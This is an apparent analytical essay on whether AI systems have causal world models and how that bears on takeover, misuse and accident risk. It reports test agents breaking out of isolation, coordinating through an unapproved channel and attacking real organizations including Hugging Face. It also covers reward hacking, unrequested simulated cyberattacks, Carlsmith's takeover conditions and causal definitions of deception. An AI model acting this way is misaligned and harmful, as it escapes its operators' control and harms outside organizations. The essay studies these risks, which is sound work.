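All twelve models worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Each task began in a new conversation, so no one had coached them through an earlier problem of the same form. Results also stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the variable names. Pearl's prediction about the inoculations may have been right about ChatGPT in 2023, but it doesn't describe these models well.

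The models were worse at recognizing what they couldn't know. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could answer a question when it couldn't, usually because the story contained something like the subsidy. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' 95 percent ranges for numerical answers also contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was good but the range was too narrow.

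Since the story describes the causes, these tasks show that models can use a causal model they are given, but not that they can discover one. Success on tasks with a fixed answer also doesn't show that a model can imagine a different world in detail. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended questions that require following the consequences of a change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6, far from a perfect score. Models did better on scientific and technical questions than on others.

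### Finding causes by experiment

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the recent tests to Pearl's raw-data test. An AI agent has to find out which variables directly affect an outcome and by how much. The variables have random strings for names. The agent can use its budget to observe cases or to run experiments, which use more of the budget but let it set some variables itself. It submits an answer when it is ready or has used up its budget.

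To see why this is difficult, suppose that one variable, X, raises another, M, by 2 for each unit, and that M raises the outcome, Y, by 3. X has no other effect on Y. An agent that raises X by one unit will see Y rise by 6, and it may wrongly report X as a direct cause. It has to hold M fixed while it changes X. In symbols, the direct effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x+1, M=m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x, M=m)]$$

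which is zero here. The opposite mistake is possible too. If X also lowered Y directly by 6, the two effects would cancel out, and an agent that changed X alone would think it did nothing.

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,800 attempts with 13 models. They traced 94.5 percent of the errors to the design of the experiments, because agents drew conclusions before they had enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it data from properly controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other variables vary. In another 15 cases, the researchers showed it the whole causal graph so that it only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments.

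A larger budget helped the agents more than a better method did. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised their success rate from 17 to 78 percent, but they mostly used the extra money to try more candidates. Even with the largest budget, only 15 percent of attempts included a controlled experiment. When the researchers supplied a five-step procedure, three models that had never controlled their experiments began to do so, but they still didn't catch up with stronger models.

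Pearl was therefore partly right. These agents are poor automated scientists by the standards of an introductory course on experimental design. But the variables had random names that no article describes, so the agents that got the right answer must have worked out at least some of the causes from the data. The task was fairly easy, since every effect was linear and no cause was hidden.

Models do worse in harder worlds. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 frontier models in 14 scenarios that included hidden common causes, faulty measurements and biased samples. The models consistently failed to uncover the underlying mechanism, and correlations misled them. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tested whether agents could reconstruct a whole causal graph with a limited number of interventions. The score combined the share of true arrows they found with the share of their claimed arrows that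 were true. The best language model scored 31.7 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for a standard algorithm and 23.6 percent for random guessing. The algorithm tended to claim too few arrows, while the language models claimed too many.

Real research would be a more convincing test than any of these, but it is hard to score. Liu and colleagues note that objective measures of research quality are often unavailable, and that models differ in what they already know about a field. If an AI makes a discovery after reading scientists' notes, it may be hard to tell how much of it was already in the notes. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where others can check a proof. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. But a proof requires no experiments,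 so this result doesn't answer Pearl's challenge.

### World models inside networks

A network might have a model that its answers don't reveal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then showed that a second, smaller program could work out from the first network's activations which squares were occupied and by which player.

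That alone is weak evidence, because a network might contain information it never uses. So they altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it shows that the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their network learned to predict orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces behind the orbits, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. It seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for one task but didn't carry over to another.

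The difference may depend partly on what each network needed for its predictions. It is hard to tell which Othello moves are legal without keeping track of the board, but a planet's past positions are a good guide to its next one even without a theory of gravity. So a network may learn only as much of the world's structure as its training task requires, though two experiments can't establish that as a rule. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about language models. Studies have found representations of objects and spatial relations inside them, but the training objective doesn't require these to be causally consistent.

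Alaswad and colleagues also invented a game, FLUX, and described its rules in ordinary language. Language models won about 11 percent of their games, made illegal moves, and lost track of the state of play. Agents with direct access to the state won about 79 percent, but they had also trained on the game, so the comparison is uneven.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and had them write a formal world model of each, covering the players, moves and possible results. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a world model that ran properly, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own version. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it in 8 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in only 1. The most common error was adding things that weren't in the game.

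These results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning and a model could lose points for dividing up a game in a different but sensible way. Still, a plan that relies on a nonexistent move will fail, however good the planning is.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People who had never seen the games solved all of them.

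The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a skilled first-time human player. On each level it is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. If the person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI gets 25 percent. An AI that tries everything will therefore get almost nothing, even if it eventually wins.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the same kind of standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model scored 99.9 percent with a set-up that preserves its reasoning between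 moves and condenses long histories.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. Some of the low scores therefore reflected the loss of what the model had already found out. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings like these, but not software built for the benchmark. Such software can make scores very misleading. With a program that people had written for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

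Astra's success is good evidence that it experiments and builds world models. It had no instructions, and on 96 percent of the levels it used fewer actions than the median human player, which is too few for much blind trial and error. ARC Prize observed it writing down the rules of the games as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. These notes record part of its world model, so the inference rests on more than the theorems about capable agents.

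It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were, since the format was public by the time of the later models and companies could have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made the puzzles, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games.

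Nor does learning a game require all of what Pearl means by causal reasoning. The player chooses the actions, so it gets data from the second level of the ladder without having to design a study. It can usually see what an action does soon afterwards, and people can learn the rules in one session. A doctor studying smoking has to deal with effects that take decades, patients who choose for themselves whether to smoke, and differences between patients that nobody has recorded. This may be why models can master a puzzle game and still forget to hold the other variables fixed in an experiment. (It may also be that stronger models would design better experiments than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.)

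### Which version of the critique fits

The strongest AI systems no longer lack causal models entirely. They recover causal structure from new stories, find some causes among variables with meaningless names, and learn the rules of games by playing them. A program that has learned only from a table of patient records may still have no causal model. If AI in general had none, the capability reading would be at its strongest, though AI agents would also be prone to accidents.

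Pearl is right that language models get most of their causal knowledge from people. If that were their only source, they would be limited to plans that people had more or less written down already, and they would repeat people's mistakes. But Astra had no manual for the games it played, so models now seem able to build on what they get from people.

The evidence best fits the mildest version of the claim, that AI has causal models but they are unreliable. Frontier models do well when a text describes the causes or when they can quickly see the effects of their actions. They do badly when causes are hidden, when they have to control an experiment, and when the right answer is that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

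On the capability reading, the protection is therefore a matter of degree and could shrink quickly. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to over 60 percent in about six months. The remaining difficulty is mostly in learning about a world with hidden causes and noisy results. People are a large part of that world, so an AI might handle software very well but still predict people's reactions badly.

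The models' overconfidence gives some support to the view that they are harder to control. An agent that rarely detects when its predictions are unreliable will act on bad ones as readily as good ones, without warning its operators. More accurate models should reduce this danger, but not the danger of an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

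## Which kinds of catastrophe require a causal model

An AI that understands software well but people badly is capable of some kinds of harm but not others, so how much its ignorance protects people depends on how a catastrophe would happen. The table sorts four routes to catastrophe by how much the AI itself would have to understand.

| Route | Causal understanding the AI needs | What a missing causal model prevents | What it makes worse |
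|---|---|---|---|
| Planned takeover | A great deal, including how people will react | Long plans in new conditions | Badly judged attempts that do damage before they fail |
| Misuse by people | Little, because the user supplies it | Help with problems that the user can't solve either | Blindness to where a harmless-sounding request leads |
| Gradual loss of control | Hardly any | Deliberate moves by the AI to make itself hard to replace | Small errors that nobody traces |
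| Accidents in systems with power | None | Very little | The number of accidents |

### Planned takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the kind of AI that might take power from people as having three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning it makes and carries out plans based on models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power over humans" and over the real-world environment.

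Strategic awareness requires a causal model by definition. An AI on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder might detect that powerful people tend to get what they want, but it couldn't determine whether their power causes this or results from it. To seek power as a means to something else, an AI has to predict what would change if it had more.

Agentic planning requires at least a world model, and probably a fuller causal model once people start changing the AI's surroundings to stop it.

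Perhaps only some advanced capabilities require a causal model. An AI could become very persuasive through practice, much as a chess program gets better at chess, without knowing why its arguments work. It is harder to see how an AI could outdo the best generals that way, because similar wars don't happen often enough to provide the practice.

An AI with no causal model fails one of the conditions in Carlsmith's scenario outright and probably a second. The capability reading is strongest here. But strategic awareness only has to be reasonably accurate, and people have written a lot about power. A language model can learn from books that whoever controls the servers is hard to switch off, but not how a particular government will respond to a particular threat. Today's models probably have strategic awareness in outline but lack much of the detail.

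Missing details can also be dangerous, because an AI that doesn't realize it lacks them might make its attempt too early. A conspirator who knows that his information is poor may wait, but the models in the tests on new stories often failed to recognize what they couldn't know. A premature attempt would probably fail and warn people, but it could do a lot of damage first.

### Deception

A takeover would probably involve deceiving people for some time. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines deception in causal terms, as intentionally causing another agent to believe something that is false and that the deceiver doesn't believe.

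Suppose a dealer knows a car has been in a crash and tells a buyer it hasn't. He deceives her if she believes him and he said it to make her believe it. We can test for that intention by asking whether he would still have had a reason to say it if she had been certain to believe it whatever he said. He wouldn't, so he said it to make her believe it.

The definition of deception excludes many of the false things that language models say. A model that repeats a popular myth and otherwise acts as though the myth were true misleads people without deceiving them. The same is true of the fast-food AI that keeps offering cheeseburgers because it has taken its own statement as evidence.

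To deceive a stranger, an agent has to predict how saying one thing instead of another would change what the stranger believes. That means predicting the effect of an intervention, which is the second level of the ladder of causation. An AI can mislead people with a stock phrase without making such a prediction. If people stop checking its work whenever it writes "I have verified this carefully", training may reward the phrase, and the AI may go on using it with no idea of its effect on readers. So the lack of a causal model offers more protection against lies made up for new situations than against misleading habits. An AI hiding a takeover from suspicious overseers would need new lies, because the overseers would keep asking new questions.

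### Misuse by people who supply the understanding

A dictator doesn't need an AI that understands politics, because he understands politics himself. Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023 that ChatGPT was already dangerous for this reason. He said that it wasn't general AI, but that dictators or greedy businesses could use it to combine and distort data and to control part of the population, and that it needed some regulation.

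*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), suggests how much such a user might gain. AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A propagandist could use such an AI even if neither he nor the AI knew why its arguments work. But he would also have to reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation and who hear from his opponents too, and controlling a population would take much more than persuading someone to donate.

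Misuse is more likely to become catastrophic if it involves weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, but it makes sense that an AI with an unreliable causal model would be most useful to well-resourced attackers, who can hire experts to catch its mistakes.

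An AI's lack of a causal model protects people mainly from unskilled attackers. A trained scientist can work out why an experiment failed even if the AI can't, but a novice would be stuck.

### Accidents in systems that have power

An AI can cause an accident without understanding anything. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that people shouldn't equate the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligence. His near-term concern was mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used, with access to the world through the software people connect it to.

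According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence. "Mediocre" no longer describes the best models well, at least in mathematics and software. But his argument about accidents only requires that a model be unreliable at something it has the power to do.

*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect dangers that nobody mentions. Each of its 455 test items combines a picture with a request that sounds harmless. For example, someone might send a photo of a small tent with a charcoal grill inside and ask how to keep the food warm overnight. An answer that simply helps with the request could lead to carbon monoxide poisoning.

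The table shows how often three models completely missed the hazard. For the second column, the researchers rewrote the requests to make a harmful intention explicit. For the third, they kept the original requests but gave each model a written safety policy for that type of hazard.

| Model | Original request | Explicit harmful intention | Original request with safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
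| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 61.5% | 6.8% | 24.0% |

The first column probably overstates how often these models miss hazards in ordinary use, because the researchers selected items on which frontier models had failed. The large improvement from adding the policy is more interesting. A policy can tell a model what to look for, but the model still has to see how its answer could cause harm in the scene. GPT-5.1 could usually do this when prompted, so in most cases it had the necessary causal knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. Wen and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't only a lack of reasoning ability. Their training method reduced one small model's miss rate from 67.5 to 5.7 percent.

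The second column also matters for misuse. Models are good at recognizing bad intentions that users state, but users with bad intentions have no reason to state them.

Some researchers propose that agents check their actions beforehand with a world model, a separate network that predicts what a command will do. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested two such networks on 700 short scripts designed to be hard to predict. When a script ran normally, the networks correctly predicted whether it would report success 97 and 88 percent of the time. When a script ran out of time or memory, they correctly predicted its final status only 49 and 1 percent of the time. They also did badly on scripts that ended in an error, but there were only 13.

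Ordinary work would include fewer scripts like these, but the networks' predictions were too optimistic in the cases a safety check is supposed to catch.

An agent that searches for a good plan makes this worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, warn that optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans, all of them harmful, and its world model mistakes a harmful plan for a safe one only 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one plan looks safe is

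$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and the agent will choose a plan that looks safe. Tien's feeding robot found a flaw in its reward model in much the same way. A poor world model can therefore be more dangerous than none if it persuades people to stop checking the plans themselves.

### Serious harm, catastrophe and gradual loss of control

Most accidents of this kind would be serious but not catastrophic. Carlsmith contrasts them with the actions of a power-seeking AI, which might try to spread and to outwit the people containing it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

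How bad an accident gets depends on what the AI controls. An AI that confuses two medicines may kill patients in one hospital, while an AI in a missile-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack might help to start a war. The two mistakes could be equally simple, so an AI's limited understanding doesn't limit the damage it can do.

Using one model everywhere also makes widespread failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use unrelated systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. About ten will fail on a typical day, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model, and each day there is a 1 percent chance of a situation it can't handle, they may all fail at once about every hundred days.

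People could also lose control without any single disaster. A company might let an AI handle its orders, then its contracts, then its hiring, because the AI usually does these jobs well. After ten years, nobody there remembers how to do them. The AI makes small mistakes along the way, and nobody can tell which of them caused the company's problems. If governments and banks do the same, people may be unable to correct the system or do without it.

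An AI without a causal model couldn't deliberately make people dependent on it, but they could still become dependent without the AI understanding how.

People hesitate to depend on something that often fails, so unreliability can slow the process down. Someone will probably watch an AI that gets one decision in ten wrong, but perhaps nobody will watch one that gets one in 100,000 wrong, even though it will still make ten mistakes a day if it makes a million decisions. The risk may therefore be highest when AI works well enough for people to stop checking it but still fails in unusual conditions.

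Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, questions the assumption that a very intelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently. He points out that people, the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" whose goals conflict and change. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that he considers something like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than a single AI pursuing the wrong goal. But he has also said that losing control to a collection of hot messes is a plausible risk.

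### The Hot Mess of AI

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test this idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the models' errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The researchers call the share of average squared error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A scale that reads 3 kilograms too high half the time and 3 too low the other half also has an average squared error of 9. Its average reading is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

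The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, as well as questions about AI safety, including how they would respond to being disconnected. They also fixed problems in real software, and the researchers recorded which tests the repaired code passed. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

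On all these tasks, errors were less consistent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer and produce more guessing, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent. But asking a model to reason more usually made its errors slightly more consistent, perhaps because it had more chance to correct itself.

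Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The errors they did make were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, which means the networks learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

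If o4-mini answers a question 32 times, averaging the answers reduces the variance to about 1/32 of that of a single answer. This doesn't work for most actions in the world, because an agent that has deleted a file can't average the deletion with 31 attempts in which it left the file alone.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They expect such failures because a language model has to be trained to optimize anything, and because small deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

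This would be partly good news for people who fear a takeover, since a takeover requires many steps toward the same end. But the researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, and this could become the main source of error. They believe their own tasks were mostly free of this problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol's reward hacking suggests that it does arise in real training.

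### What inconsistent answers reveal about goals

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It measures what share of a model's error is random, regardless of how much error there is. A model that almost never fails could therefore score close to 1 if its few failures were random, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. He also thinks the results on size lean against the Hot Mess paper's claim, because larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most of the experiments.

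The researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligent AI. They revised the blog post but defended the finding about longer reasoning, which they called extremely robust. They also argued that an AI whose failures are mostly random would be better, because it is less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal every time.

That depends on what happens within each failure. Suppose an AI either misbehaves or doesn't, and that it misbehaves with probability p. On the squared-error version of the measure, the error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is then

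$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

so the rarer the misbehaviour, the more incoherent it seems.

According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards turned off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated cyberattack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, Astra's misbehaviour would be 71 percent incoherent and Sol's 94 percent. But completing an attack requires a series of steps that all serve the same purpose, so an AI can be inconsistent about whether to attack and still be quite consistent once it has started.

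The tests are also limited because bias is defined only where there is a right answer. A model that doesn't know any chemistry may give a different wrong answer to a chemistry question every time, which tells us little about what it would do if it had a chance to gain something. An AI that was hiding a goal might show no sign of it on a science test. The researchers reply that such an AI would have high bias, because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted result. That is true only of tests where the AI acted on its goal.

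*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the main finding may have a simpler explanation, because a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the variety in answers comes from the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

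One LessWrong reader offered a partial defence. A very capable AI with the wrong goal would generally know the best way to achieve that goal and would keep choosing it, so its failures would be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agents. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that an AI is not both very capable and pursuing the wrong goal. The same reader thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak", which seems about right. The models are also more than a year old, and none of them could work on its own for nearly as long as today's best agents.

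Even a real loss of consistency might not make AI safe. Sohl-Dickstein has suggested that an AI's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an AI that is ten times as capable and half as coherent is still five times as effective.

### Agents that reached real organizations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

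Anthropic disclosed at the end of the same month that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The agents may have misunderstood their situation. An agent in a hacking test has reason to think that whatever it can reach is part of the test. If it mistakes a real company for a practice target, a better model of its situation might stop it. This explanation seems to fit Anthropic's cases fairly well, since the evaluations were misconfigured. It also fits LeCun's view that leaky test environments were to blame.

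The other possibility is that the agents understood their situation well enough and were pursuing a score. METR concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers. Like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, this suggests that they had a fairly accurate causal model of the test. A more accurate causal model wouldn't have removed their interest in the scorer.

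Both explanations may be partly true. An agent could know exactly how to get into a company's systems and why this might help its score, but have only a vague idea that real people would be harmed. Or it could know clearly that people would be harmed and give this no weight, as GPT-5.1 often did with hazards until someone gave it a safety policy. METR's finding about motive doesn't show which of these happened.

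The Hugging Face attack also fits poorly with the picture of AI harm as an industrial accident. OpenAI didn't intend it, but hundreds of agents worked toward the same end and shared what they learned. The agents weren't consistent with one another, since about 500 didn't join, but the attack happened anyway. If enough copies of an AI are running, a harmful plan can go ahead even when many of them take no part.

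Agents can already plan and carry out substantial harm with a level of causal understanding that critics of AI call deficient. Breaking into computer systems suits them especially well because the effects of most actions appear at once, failed attempts often do little to set them back, and people have written a great deal about how such systems work.

A takeover would be much harder. Of Carlsmith's three properties, the agents clearly showed agentic planning, and their hacking was skilled enough to succeed against a real company. But they seem to have understood only a test and its scorer. METR's finding about their motive does not suggest that they were thinking about what they could do with power over people.

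The agents were discovered, as the capability reading would predict for agents that are bad at anticipating people, but not quickly. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The capability reading depends on people catching an AI's blunders while they can still switch it off, but OpenAI made this connection a week after the attack had ended.

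## How the two readings should enter a probability estimate

The lack of a causal world model can make an AI takeover less likely and accidents more likely. To find its overall effect on the risk of catastrophe, we have to estimate separately how much takeover and accidents each contribute to that risk.

Let c be the probability that AI becomes capable of a takeover by a certain date. Let m be the probability of a catastrophe if it does, and a the probability of a catastrophe by another route, such as an accident or misuse, if it doesn't. The total probability is

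$$P = cm + (1-c)a$$

The capability reading implies that c is lower than it seems, and the control reading implies that m and a are higher. These claims are compatible. The formula combines arguments that Pearl, LeCun, Langosco and others made for different purposes. The numbers in the table and in the later examples that use the formula are invented.

| View of the critique | c | m | a | Total |
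|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5.5% |
| Accepts only the capability reading | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.8% |
| Accepts only the control reading | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 11.0% |
| Accepts both | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.6% |

The first total is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. Accepting only the capability reading halves that estimate, accepting only the control reading doubles it, and accepting both leaves it almost unchanged.

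The cancellation depends on the particular numbers chosen. In general, reducing c by 0.3 reduces the total by 0.3 × (m − a), which is 2.7 points in the second row. The capability reading is therefore reassuring only if an AI that can take over is much more dangerous than one that can't. Someone who worries mainly about industrial accidents, as Sohl-Dickstein does, may give a and m similar values, in which case changing c barely changes the total.

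### Faults that a capable AI would still have

It was probably a mistake to double m. That number applies only to an AI that can take over. If taking over requires a causal model, as the theorems about capable agents suggest, then any such AI has one, and confusion about the world gives us no reason to raise m. The critique would still cut c to 0.2 and double a to 0.02, but m would go back to 0.10:

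$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.036$$

The estimate then falls from 5.5 to 3.6 percent.

A better model of the world doesn't correct confusion about the objective, so this confusion may keep m high, but it isn't necessarily a reason to raise m. Someone who chose m = 0.10 with this confusion in mind has already counted it and shouldn't count it again after reading Pearl. If the critique gives him new evidence and he raises m to 0.15, the total is 4.6 percent.

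An AI with the wrong goal also wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Rory Svarc makes this objection to a paper on AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who summarize it in a reply to their critics. He points out that nation-states often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and his co-authors sympathize, but answer that states hold back partly because they fear what their rivals could do to them, which requires rivals of roughly comparable power. An AI that could take over might have little to fear from people. Svarc's objection is therefore a reason to keep m well below 1, but it carries less weight for more powerful AIs.

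Few people are certain that the critique is right. Suppose someone gives it a 30 percent chance, and accepts that it would leave m at 0.10. His estimate is

$$0.3 \times 3.6\% + 0.7 \times 5.5\% = 4.9\%$$

which is only about half a point lower than if he had dismissed the critique completely.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as existential catastrophes. It suggests that readers more interested in disasters that kill millions can estimate "P(gloom)" instead of P(doom), the usual name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

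An accident could kill millions much more easily than it could destroy humanity, so the broader definition raises a more than it raises m. If m is now 0.12 and a is 0.05, the total without the critique is 8.5 percent. If the critique lowers c to 0.2 and doubles a to 0.10, the total rises to 10.4 percent. Someone could therefore consistently respond to Pearl by lowering their estimate of extinction risk and raising their estimate of the risk of a disaster that kills millions.

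### How long the gap might last

The estimate of c needs a date, because AI might acquire a causal model before then. Suppose the gap has a 10 percent chance of closing in any year in which it is still open. The probability that it closes within n years is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 27 percent for three years, 65 percent for ten and 96 percent for thirty.

If AI can't become capable of a takeover while the gap is open, we can estimate c by multiplying these figures by what c would be without the gap. This ignores any time AI would need to become capable after the gap closed. The gap cuts c by almost three quarters over three years, but by only about 4 percent of its value over thirty years. So two people who agree about what AI lacks might disagree about how reassuring this is because one is thinking of 2029 and the other of 2056.

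A 10 percent chance may also be too low, given how quickly AI improved at the ARC-AGI-3 games, though people are harder to predict than puzzles. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, the gap has a 66 percent chance of closing within three years.

Pearl doesn't describe the gap as permanent. Sam Harris interviewed him in January 2026 for Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. According to an automatic transcript, Pearl said that general AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, not just more data and computing power. But when Harris asked about an AI that improves itself and escapes human control, Pearl said he saw no computational impediment to "that horrifying dream". This position fits a low value of c for the next few years and a much higher one for the long run. It gives little guidance on how quickly c should rise, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

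A delay could also change m. If researchers used the extra years to halve m, the total would be 3 percent even after c returned to 0.5 and a to 0.01. But *AI Survival Stories* warns that people will find it harder to resist further AI development as they build AI into their private lives, culture and economy. If they spend a decade becoming dependent on systems with poor causal models, a will rise as well.

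### Early failures as warnings

An AI that misjudges the effects of its actions is likely to get caught. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak AI seeks power against people's wishes, perhaps by lying to them or escaping a contained environment, while they can still correct it. If such incidents make people more careful, a poor causal model might reduce m. In the example that gave 3.6 percent, cutting m from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower the total to 2.6 percent.

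Not every failure is a warning of this kind. Carlsmith says that false statements by GPT-3, an early language model, are not, because the most worrying kinds of power-seeking require an AI to model itself, people and the difference between training and use. Similarly, a robot adjusting a barometer to improve the weather is very little evidence of whether a better-informed robot would try to escape.

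The incidents of 2026 were much closer to what Carlsmith had in mind, and companies did respond. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

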